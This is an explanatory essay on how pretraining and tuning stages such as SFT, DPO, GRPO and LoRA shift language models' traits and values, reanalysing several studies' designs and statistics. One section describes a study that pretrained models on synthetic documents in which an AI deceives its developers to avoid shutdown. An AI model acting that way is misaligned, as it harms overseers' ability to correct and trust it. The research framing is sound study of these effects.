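Only some developers publish these checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its OLMo models and for Tülu 3, which it made by tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Instella-MoE also has them. SmolLM2 and Zephyr have separate versions from before and after DPO, so *Coopshift* could include them. The closed GPT, Claude and Gemini models have no comparable public checkpoints, so research on tuning stages relies on a small group of open models.

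The effect of each tuning step depends on the steps before it. The −0.3 is the effect of preference optimisation on a model that had already been through that developer's supervised fine-tuning, and the same preference data might affect another model differently. Each checkpoint also usually comes from a single training run, so a small change may reflect the random seed. The comprehension items should be given at every stage too, since most of the gain in following the format may come with supervised fine-tuning. If c jumps at that stage and then stays level, the later changes in score are easier to interpret as changes in the trait than the first one.

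## Isolating the effect of tuning data and tuning method

Researchers can't separate the effect of the tuning data from that of the tuning method by testing a checkpoint from each stage. They have to run the tuning themselves, starting every run from the same checkpoint and changing only the data or only the method. The runs should also match in the number of examples, tokens and training steps, the format of the answers, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters.

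It is often impossible to match all of these at once. A step is one update of the parameters after a batch of examples, so

steps = examples × passes through the data / batch size

Two datasets with equal numbers of examples still differ in tokens if one has longer answers. The researcher can select examples of similar length, or run the comparison twice, once matching the number of examples and once the number of tokens. The format of the examples also matters because training on numbered choices, unlike training on essays, teaches a model to answer questionnaires, which can move its scores away from the midpoint.

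### Two datasets on the same base models

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) on each of two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca consists of tasks and answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model. They measured the models' values from free-text answers to 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and they averaged these estimates over each topic's questions to get three stance probabilities. Two authors checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%.

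Bhatia and colleagues use two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the stance probability at the end of a training phase minus the probability at its start. Drift time is the fraction of the phase's steps completed before the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual highest or lowest value.

On immigration, tuning the 3B Llama model on WildChat raised its neutral stance by 0.38, while tuning it on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. These shifts match the stances in the datasets, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. Much of the added neutrality may therefore be refusals, which a questionnaire study would have recorded as missing answers.

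The WildChat run was longer than the Alpaca run. With three passes and a batch size of 128, WildChat's 255,751 training examples gave about 5,990 steps, while Alpaca's 46,801 gave about 1,100. The WildChat model's neutral stance had a drift time of 0.09, or about 540 steps, which is about half of the Alpaca model's total. A shortage of steps is therefore unlikely to explain why Alpaca left neutrality unchanged. Cutting WildChat down to 46,801 examples would have settled the question with little extra effort.

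Earlier evidence that tuning data shape trait scores came from comparing released models. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in everyday situations. They report that alignment tuning raises agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowers extraversion, openness, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They use "alignment tuning" for SFT and reinforcement learning together, so these changes can't be attributed to a particular dataset or method. The results also partly conflict with those of Han and colleagues, who found higher openness after tuning and no significant change in extraversion or conscientiousness. The two groups used different models and different kinds of question, and either difference could explain the conflict.

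### Why comparing SFT with DPO doesn't isolate the method

Comparing an SFT model with the same model after DPO does not isolate the tuning method, because the DPO model has also seen new text, usually written by other people or other models, and has trained for longer. A better control is to give a second copy of the SFT model further SFT on the preferred answers alone, for the same number of steps as the DPO copy. Both copies then see the same prompts and preferred answers, but only the DPO copy learns from the rejected ones.

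The table shows invented agreeableness scores.

| Further training after SFT | Agreeableness |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 3.6 |
| DPO on the preferred and rejected answers | 3.7 |

Without the control in the middle row, a researcher would attribute the full rise of 0.5 to DPO. Imitating the preferred answers produces a rise of 0.4, so the rejected answers and the DPO procedure account for only 0.1. Training another copy for longer on the original SFT data would show how much of the 0.4 comes from the additional training.

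DPO processes two answers per prompt, so even with prompts and steps matched, it processes roughly twice as many tokens as the SFT control. The learning rate is harder to match, because a rate that works for SFT may be too high for DPO. A researcher can try several rates for each method and report the trait score at each one. If DPO changes agreeableness more than the SFT control does at all reasonable rates, the tuning method probably affects the trait.

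### Preference pairs that differ in style but not in values

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models further on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is similar to DPO but stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers once it reaches a set margin. They report minimal or no drift, which somewhat understates the changes. On climate change, UltraFeedback raised support by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca had added to support for immigration. Still, most shifts were smaller than those from WildChat.

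They attribute this to the small value gap in these datasets. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Training a model to choose between two neutral answers about abortion does little to make it less neutral.

To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They labeled the supporting answers as preferred in one set of training runs and reversed the labels on the same pairs in the other. The table gives the average change across the 11 topics for the 3B Llama model that had first been trained on WildChat.

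| Method | Change in support when supporting answers are preferred | Change in opposition when opposing answers are preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |

When the preference data had a wide value gap, DPO moved stances as much as SFT had, which supports the explanation. So the paper's conclusion that SFT is the main source of a model's values holds for the preference data developers commonly use, but not for DPO in general. SFT also has the advantage of coming first, when a base model is only beginning to answer questions and its stances have the most room to change.

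The ranking of the three methods is less secure, because DPO ran at a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty. They attribute SimPO's small effect to the method's structure, because varying the margin made little difference. But a low learning rate would also keep the drift small whatever the margin. They used the learning rates recommended for each method, so the comparison is fair for someone who follows those recommendations, but it can't show how the methods would differ under equal conditions.

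They also conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already favours and moves it only partway towards one it doesn't. The immigration figures fit this, at +0.53 for support and +0.46 for opposition. The averages in the table show slightly larger shifts towards stances the model doesn't favour, although a rare stance has more room to grow.

### Eleven mixtures and five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, come closer to changing one thing at a time. They chose questions from American opinion surveys where two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had majority answers on opposite sides of the scale. They rewrote half of these questions in 25 versions each and used them to make eleven training corpora. The corpora had the same prompts and number of examples, but the share of examples giving the first group's answer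 varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers did this for groups defined by party, education and religion, using the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

Each model followed five training paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt (eight here) and is trained towards those with above-average rewards. All paths began with SFT because the untuned base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, so their answers were not evidence of their opinions.

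Liu and colleagues define the agreement score as

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the first and the second group. The amplification score is Agr(p) − p when p is above 0.5, and p − Agr(p) when p is below 0.5. Suppose that 70% of a corpus carries Democratic answers, and that the tuned model gives the Democratic answer to 88 of 100 questions, the Republican answer to 10 and some other answer to 2. Its agreement score is 88/98, or 0.90, and its amplification score is 0.90 − 0.70 = +0.20, so the model is more one-sided than its training data.

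The table shows amplification scores averaged over the three models and three attributes. The largest possible average is 0.25, because a corpus that is already 90% one-sided leaves little to amplify. Confidence runs from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1.

| Training path | Amplification, questions in the corpus | Amplification, other questions | Confidence with a balanced corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
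| SFT | +0.15 | −0.05 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +0.17 | −0.07 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +0.09 | −0.08 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +0.04 | −0.10 | above 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +0.13 | −0.09 | nearly 0.8 |

On questions the corpus covered, every path amplified the imbalance on average. On other questions, the models still leaned towards the group with more examples, but by less than the corpus did. The result for covered questions held with two more random seeds and with general task data added to the corpus.

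Some of the amplification comes from the scoring, which counts only a model's most likely answer. If 70% of the answers to a question in the tuning data went one way, a model that learned to give that answer 70% of the time would match its data perfectly. But its agreement score would be 1 and its amplification +0.30. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing full answer distributions. Amplification remained positive for all five paths but fell, most of all after SFT, where confidence is lowest. They acknowledge that the order of the paths depends on which score they use.

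Answer format also affected the results. When the models learned to write out their reasoning before choosing an option, their agreement scores on covered questions stayed close to the proportions in the corpus. A study that trained one copy of a model on direct answers and another on reasoned answers would find a difference in opinions even if both datasets had the same mix of opinions.

### Whether the order of stages matters

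The two longest paths contain the same three methods, but their amplification scores are +0.04 and +0.13. Liu and colleagues infer that the order of the methods matters. They suggest that DPO makes a model confident, so the eight answers it writes during a later GRPO stage tend to agree. If all eight choose the same option, their rewards barely differ and GRPO has little to learn from. DPO doesn't have this problem because it learns from written pairs.

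The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the order. Only the last stage used the unbalanced corpus, and every earlier stage used a balanced one, so swapping GRPO and DPO also changed which method received the unbalanced data. That change could explain the gap. To test order alone, both stages would need the same mixture in both runs. A cleaner comparison in the table is between GRPO directly after SFT (+0.09) and GRPO after SFT and a balanced DPO stage (+0.04), because GRPO received the unbalanced data both times. It suggests that earlier DPO does weaken the later stage.

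### Removing a preference that a model already has

Liu and colleagues next made eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B with Democratic agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and tried to bring each back to 0.5 with further training. A second round of SFT always succeeded with a corpus that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO with a balanced corpus barely changed the models' scores, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5.

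This experiment contains the preferred-answers control, because the second SFT stage and the DPO stage start from the same model and use the same prompts and preferred answers. But SFT's learning rate was 40 times as high as DPO's, which could be why SFT erased old preferences so easily.

The mathematics of the two methods suggests that the rate isn't the whole explanation. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, where the data prefer A in a share p of cases. SFT moves the probability of A towards p from any starting point. DPO measures the model against a frozen copy of itself from before the stage, and a coefficient β sets how strongly it stays tied to that copy. The DPO loss is smallest when

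new odds of A = old odds of A × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

When p = 0.5, the bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. DPO on a perfectly balanced corpus therefore doesn't remove an existing preference, whatever the learning rate.

The formula also fits the other results. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a 60:40 corpus multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began with no preference would then choose A 98% of the time, which is strong amplification. A model that began at 1,000 to 1 against A would still prefer B, and would reach even odds only if about two thirds of the examples favoured A. Actual training may stop well short of the minimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect rather than its size.

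Models trained with both DPO and GRPO were the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the Qwen models and 8 of the OLMo models did not reach equal agreement under any final mixture. When DPO came last, 3 Llama models and 7 Qwen models failed, but no OLMo models did. When only one of the two methods followed SFT, at most two models per base model failed. However, the first two stages of the longer paths had both used the original one-sided corpus, and a preference trained in over two stages might be harder to remove regardless of the methods.

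### Equal scores with unequal stability

An agreement score reflects which answer is most likely, but not how much more likely it is than the alternatives. Two models can both give the Democratic answer to 90 of 100 questions, one with a probability of 0.52 on each and the other with 0.98. A small shift in these probabilities will change many of the first model's answers and few of the second's.

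Liu and colleagues measured this with a flip rate. The flip rate is the share of answers matching the group a model favours that an intervention switches to the other group's answer. They tried five interventions. Two changed the prompt, by citing a source that backs the opposing answer or by instructing the model to give that answer. One, steering, added a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. The other two changed the model's parameters, by scaling down the update from the last training stage or by training on opposing answers. The table covers Llama models that were trained in two stages and leaned Democratic at the end.

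| Leaning after the first stage | Cited source | Instruction | Steering | Scaled-down update | Opposing training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Republican | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Models with a neutral first stage were the easiest to sway through the prompt, possibly because their answers were decided by narrower margins. Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic resisted prompts but changed when the researchers altered their parameters. The 0.59 result for scaling down the update follows almost directly from the procedure, since shrinking the update that reversed a preference brings back the old one. The effect of opposing training, which is more informative, was modest here at 0.37 but reached 0.83 for models that had reversed over three stages, compared with 0.28 for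 those that had leaned Democratic throughout.

The scores in each row are only roughly equal, because "Democratic" covers everything above 0.6. Even so, a study that tunes two models to the same trait score shouldn't assume they will respond alike to a new system prompt or further training. Reporting the average probability gap between the top two answers alongside the score would show part of the difference between the models.

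### Checking for side effects

A dataset meant to change one trait may also change a model's reading comprehension, the length of its answers or which option label it tends to choose. Any of these changes could produce the difference that the researcher attributes to the trait.

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned four chat models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 2.5, towards either the Thinking or the Feeling side of the Myers–Briggs questionnaire. Thinking stands for logic and consistency, and Feeling for personal values and concern for others. They trained both versions of each model with DPO on the same 12,159 pairs of answers, reversing which answer was preferred to turn the Thinking dataset into the Feeling one. The prompts, texts and method were therefore identical, but the number of training steps may have differed because training stopped when the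 loss levelled off. Each version was trained with a single seed.

The tuning changed the questionnaire answers in the intended direction in all four models, though the Thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B differed from the original on only two of 46 answers. The researchers then tested the models on arithmetic, school science and reading comprehension. Of the 24 changes in accuracy, 22 were below 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was a fall of 2.25 points. They conclude that basic abilities stayed broadly stable.

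Two features of these checks weaken that conclusion. First, the original Qwen models scored only 12% and 16% on the arithmetic test, while the smaller Llama model scored 79%. Scores that low probably reflect a problem with how the models gave their answers or how the software read them, and they leave little room to detect a loss. Second, with 2,000 questions and an accuracy near 80%, the difference between two independent scores has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, though comparing the models question by question narrows this. To claim that tuning had no side effect, a researcher should choose a tolerable loss in advance, say 2 points, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

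The reversed labels allow another check. If tuning towards Thinking and tuning towards Feeling both move a score in the same direction, that movement comes from the tuning itself rather than the trait. The average of the two shifts estimates this common effect. The table shows this calculation for the Llama 3.2 3B percentages.

| Measure | Original | Thinking | Feeling | Common shift | Feeling minus Thinking |
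|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic accuracy | 79.23 | 78.54 | 78.38 | −0.77 | −0.16 |
| Reading comprehension accuracy | 73.50 | 71.25 | 75.15 | −0.30 | +3.90 |
| Indirect replies judged unclear | 23.9 | 2.7 | 72.4 | +13.7 | +69.7 |
| Choice of the less-tested machine | 74.3 | 84.2 | 31.3 | −16.6 | −52.9 |

The shared shifts on the last two measures are large, even though the accuracy tests barely moved. Someone who compared only the Feeling version with the original would attribute the whole 43-point fall on the machine task to the trait, when part of it may come from any DPO training on these texts.

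The last two rows also show that traits are hard to separate from abilities and habits. Judging whether an indirect reply means yes or no is a reading task with right answers, and the Thinking versions of all four models did better on it than the originals. In the machine task, the paper describes machine A as having one earlier result and machine B as having three. Unless the researchers swapped the labels, a model that came to prefer the letter B would look cautious. Adding comprehension items, refusal rates, answer lengths and a label swap to the capability tests would check for the side effects most likely to be mistaken for a trait.

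*More Than Just Style* also reports that trained tendencies persist under a prompt asking for the opposite style in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. A tendency counts as persisting if the shift from the original model keeps its direction, whatever its size. In the machine task, the Feeling version was 43 points below the original without a prompt and 12.3 points below when both received a Thinking prompt. This counts as persisting, even though the prompt removed more than two thirds of the difference.

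### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Researchers with limited hardware often don't update all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their effect. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 64 adjusts about 524,000, or 3%. The low rank limits the kinds of change the model can learn, so the same dataset could shift a trait by different amounts under the two methods.

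This makes LoRA a possible confound whenever one model in a comparison had full fine-tuning and the other didn't, as when a researcher compares their own LoRA model with a developer's release. It also complicates comparisons between studies. Bhatia and colleagues updated all parameters, with an SFT learning rate of 0.00002, while Liu and colleagues used LoRA in their opinion-mixture experiments, with a learning rate ten times as high. LoRA settings also differ between studies. The opinion-mixture experiments used a rank (r) of 64 and an α of 16, so α/r is 0.25, whereas *More Than Just Style* used a rank of 32 and an α of 64, so α/r is 2.

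There is little direct evidence on how much the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects traits. Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen 3 4B with full fine-tuning and still found amplification, which suggests that the direction of the effect doesn't depend on LoRA, though its size might. A researcher can test this by tuning copies of a small model on each dataset with each method, using a suitable learning rate for each method. If one dataset raises agreeableness by 0.5 more than the other under full fine-tuning and by 0.45 more under LoRA, LoRA is probably good enough for the larger models. If the LoRA difference is only 0.1, a LoRA experiment would badly underestimate the data's effect in a developer's own training.

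## Separating the effect of pretraining from the effect of tuning

Tuning copies of one base model on different datasets can show the effect of the tuning data, but not the effect of pretraining, because all the copies share one pretraining corpus. To measure the effect of pretraining, a researcher can pretrain models on different corpora and then tune them identically. An alternative that requires less compute is to take several existing base models and tune each on each of several datasets.

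### Changing the corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Alignment Pretraining* whether a model trained on many accounts of AI systems misbehaving makes bad choices when told in a prompt that it is an AI. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on corpora with different content about AI. This took a lot of compute, about 20,000 processor-hours per run.

Every model learned from 500 billion tokens of web text and then from 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the base models would know the format of the test. The four main corpora were:

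- the web text as it was
- the same text after a blocklist had removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds (9% of the pretraining documents), with repeats of other documents in their place
- the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI takes a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down
- the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which the AI takes the aligned action instead

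The test has 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from articles and textbooks on AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents of each kind on similar scenarios. They generated none for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text. They asked the models every question in eight formats (four layouts, each with the options in both orders).

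The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last two rows are for models that were trained on the synthetic documents only in a short extra stage after midtraining. The last column gives results for the article questions again, after tuning and without a system prompt.

| Pretraining data | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Tuned, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|
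| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Misaligned documents at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Aligned documents at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The headline result is the fall from 45% to 9%, but choosing at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence of any leaning. That model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position, which pulls an average over both orders towards 50%. A cleaner contrast is between the two models trained on synthetic documents throughout, which scored 51% and 9%. They had roughly the same amount of added text on the same scenarios and differed mainly in what the AI in the text did. The pair trained on the documents at the end differed even more, scoring 74% and 1%, so these base models could plainly understand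 the questions and answer either way.

Tice and colleagues trained each variant once. Their error bars cover the eight question formats and say nothing about how much a second training run would differ from the first. Suppose that the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 7 points, so the drop of 36 points is far outside the noise and the rise of 6 points from misaligned documents is well inside it. The drop also has some replication within the paper. Six variants received aligned documents, at different stages and with or without filtering, and none of them chose the misaligned action on more than 9.2% of the article questions. (Several of the six share a pretraining run, so they aren't six independent tests.)

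All the variants then went through the same tuning on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents throughout shrank from 36 points to 22, and the benefit of filtering shrank from 14 points to 4. The model with misaligned documents throughout ended 8 points below the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to remove. This can't be true in general, because the model given the same kind of document at the end stayed 11 points above the unfiltered model. The model with misaligned documents throughout had also become markedly less misaligned early in midtraining, for reasons they could not explain. A second run would show whether its result is due to the corpus or to chance.

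The same tuning lowered the score by 28 points in one base model and raised it by 14 in another. A researcher who tested only one of these models would have measured a different effect depending on which one they chose.

Tice and colleagues also gave their base models TRAIT, the everyday-situations test by Lee and colleagues, and found minimal differences on the Big Five, though the aligned documents lowered Machiavellianism and psychopathy. They conclude that documents about AI in high-stakes situations may have a fairly narrow effect on general personality, which seems right. But they didn't write the documents to influence sociability or tidiness, so the result doesn't show that pretraining has little influence on the Big Five.

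They also checked for side effects and found that average accuracy on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 points in the tuned models with aligned documents, a drop they regard as minor. But in the variant with aligned documents throughout, scores fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on an easy science test and from 0.66 to 0.55 on a test of physical common sense. Because each model was trained only once, nobody can tell whether the documents or chance variation between runs caused those losses. A trait study with this design would need to show that the weaker model still understood the items.

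### Early and late exposure

Tice and colleagues used ten times as many synthetic tokens in the models that saw them throughout pretraining as in those that saw them only late, yet late insertion worked about as well after tuning (15% misaligned choices against 13%). If that held for traits in general, a researcher could add text to a finished base model and avoid the expense of pretraining a new one.

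Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that this does not hold for everything. They had a language model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a corpus, judging the content by a written list of principles. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in the final phase. In that phase, the second model was given the commented documents again, but the loss was computed only on the comments, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens. This makes the comparison an unusually tight test of timing. Both models then received the same tuning.

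Minder and colleagues measured values using moral dilemmas in which each option favours a value such as truthfulness or care, and ranked 16 values by how the models chose. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the 3-billion-parameter model with comments throughout, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the model with late comments and the models with no comments. Late comments were enough, however, to make a model resist prompts designed to trick it into harmful answers.

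The two papers may disagree about timing because their tests differ in how closely they resemble the training text. The synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe scenarios like those in its test, while the dilemmas in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* covered situations and values that the comments never targeted. Perhaps a model can learn specific conduct late in training but needs longer exposure to apply a general principle to new cases. This is a guess, since the models also differ in size, corpus and tuning. If it is right, text that doesn't change a questionnaire score when added late might still have changed it if included from the start.

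Minder and colleagues also varied the tuning data. In one version, the answers expressed the same principles as the comments, while the other paired the same prompts with the original answers from public datasets. The comments helped less with the original answers. The effect of the corpus therefore depended on the tuning data, just as the effect of tuning depended on the corpus in *Alignment Pretraining*, and a study can detect this only by varying both stages.

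### What the public suites allow

Researchers who can't afford pretraining can test models that other groups pretrained for controlled comparisons. *Alignment Pretraining* and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* both release their models, whose training data differs in specific, known documents. The models in two older suites differ more broadly in their training data, or only in their random seed.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1,050 base models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes up to a billion parameters and with three seeds each. They wanted to predict which corpus gives the most capable model, and tested the models only on knowledge and reasoning. But some of the corpora are promising for trait research, including Dolma 1.7 (a standard mixture of web pages, books, papers and forums), the same mixture without Reddit, and the same mixture without Flan, a large set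 of instructions and answers. With these, a researcher could test whether forum arguments make a model less agreeable, or how much of an assistant's manner comes from instruction data in the corpus.

A study of the Reddit question could take the three billion-parameter models trained on each corpus, tune all six identically, and compare their agreeableness. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of

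0.10 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.08

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.23 points on either side of the estimate. The suite is therefore large enough to detect a large effect of Reddit but probably not a modest one. Only the billion-parameter models have three complete runs, because Magnusson and colleagues stopped the second and third runs at the other sizes a quarter of the way through training.

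Because the number of training tokens stays the same, a model trained without Reddit is trained on more of everything else. The comparison is therefore between Reddit and a bit more of the remaining mixture. Models this small also may not answer questionnaires meaningfully, even after tuning. The comprehension items described earlier would show whether they do.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, kept the corpus fixed and varied the seed. For each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, the suite has ten runs that differ in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. The average accuracy of models of the same size was mostly stable, apart from two of the ten runs at the largest size. A study that used one run at that size would have had a one in five chance of picking an outlier.

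Individual answers were much less stable than averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, and found values of about 0.5. On a question with four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models agree on 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%, of the items. Two models that differ only in their seed can therefore get the same score while answering more than a third of the questions differently. If trait items behave like this, a ten-item scale will be far less reproducible across pretraining runs than a benchmark with thousands of questions.

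Scores for gender bias, the study's closest measure to a trait, varied a lot. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that poor test items and small tests caused this variation, rather than real differences between the models. Either way, a difference between two single runs on such a measure is weak evidence about their corpora. Tice and colleagues cite *PolyPythias* as evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds, but that stability is clearest for average accuracy, which their experiment doesn't measure.

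More sets of models that differ only in seed are now available. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses such sets from the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families. Researchers have so far used these families mainly to study abilities and training dynamics, but trait researchers can use them to estimate error bars. For example, if models trained on two corpora differ by 0.2 in agreeableness, a researcher can check how much scores vary across ten seeds on a single corpus.

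### The crossed design

A researcher without a controlled pretraining suite can use a crossed design. In the simplest version, the researcher tunes two base models on each of two datasets, which gives four kinds of tuned model, and repeats each combination with several seeds.

Suppose the outcome is a score for some bias, averaged over three seeds per cell.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
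| Base A | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Base B | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.30 | |

The base effect is the difference between the row averages, 0.33 − 0.17 = 0.16. The data effect is the difference between the column averages, 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Switching from dataset 1 to dataset 2 adds 0.06 to base A and 0.14 to base B. The interaction is the difference between those two changes, 0.06 − 0.14 = −0.08.

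If seeds have a standard deviation of 0.05, each cell average has a standard error of 0.05/√3 = 0.029. Each main effect (the base effect or the data effect) is half the sum of two differences between cells, so its standard error is also 0.029. The interaction adds and subtracts all four cells without halving, so its standard error is twice as large, 0.058. The base effect is 5.5 standard errors from zero and the data effect 3.5, but the interaction is only 1.4. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to +0.05, which includes both zero and an interaction larger than either main effect. Halving the interaction's standard error would take twelve seeds per cell instead of three. A study can therefore establish both main effects without establishing whether the difference between the two datasets is the same for both models.

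Main effects can be misleading when the interaction is large. If dataset 2 had raised base A's score by 0.20 and lowered base B's by 0.20, the data effect would be zero, and someone reading only the main effects would conclude that the tuning data didn't matter. Publishing the four cell averages lets readers see both changes.

### OLMo and T5 on each other's data

Itzhak and colleagues used this design to find the origin of cognitive biases. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B separately on Flan and on Tulu-2, a smaller set of conversations between users and assistants, with three seeds per combination. They scored each of the 12 resulting models on 32 biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a question, one of which contained a cue meant to trigger the bias. For anchoring, for example, one version asks how much of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the model intends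 to allocate more than 74%.

They treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups, using the silhouette score. For one model, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other models in its group and b its average distance to the models in the other group. The score for a grouping is the average over models. It can range from −1 to 1, and is near 0 when the groups are no tighter than the collection as a whole.

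Itzhak and colleagues found a silhouette score of 0.104 when they grouped models by base model and 0.028 when they grouped them by tuning data, against 0.014 for random groups. Only the score for base model was significant in a comparison with shuffled labels. An algorithm that split the models into two groups without using any labels also reached 0.104. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining and that tuning adjusts them only slightly.

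The direction of this result is credible, but the conclusion overstates it. A silhouette score of 0.104 indicates weak clusters. Models with the same base were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different bases were 1.33 apart. Sharing a base therefore made two models 11% closer, while sharing tuning data made them 4% closer.

The tuning data also look more important in the paper's other analysis, which gives each model 6,000 scores, one for each scenario, rather than averaging them into 32. The silhouettes were 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the tuning data, both significant. Averaging over scenarios had hidden part of the tuning data's effect.

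The paper lists the scores for all 12 models, so we can apply the arithmetic of the 2×2 example to each bias. The results for two of the biases are opposite.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Base effect (OLMo − T5) | Data effect (Tulu-2 − Flan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | +0.38 | +0.04 |
| Negativity | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 | +0.09 | −0.38 |

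Framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, depended mainly on the base model. Negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news extra weight, appeared to depend mainly on the tuning data, but that estimate is uncertain because scores varied across random seeds. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias. Of all 32 biases, the base model had the larger effect on 18 and the tuning data on 13.

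Adding up the squared differences over all biases divides the variation among the 12 models into four parts.

| Source | Share of variation | Share expected if only seeds mattered | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 7% | 13% |
| Tuning data | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| Interaction | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Seeds | 56% | | |

The third column is there because the averages of a few noisy runs will differ even if neither the base model nor the tuning data has any effect. After allowing for this, the base model accounts for about twice as much variation as the tuning data. That supports Itzhak and colleagues' ranking, but the effect of tuning is still too large to call a minor adjustment. Itzhak and colleagues describe seed variability as moderate, which is fair for the average bias, but the seed alone accounts for more than half of the variation between these models.

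### What "pretraining" stands for in this result

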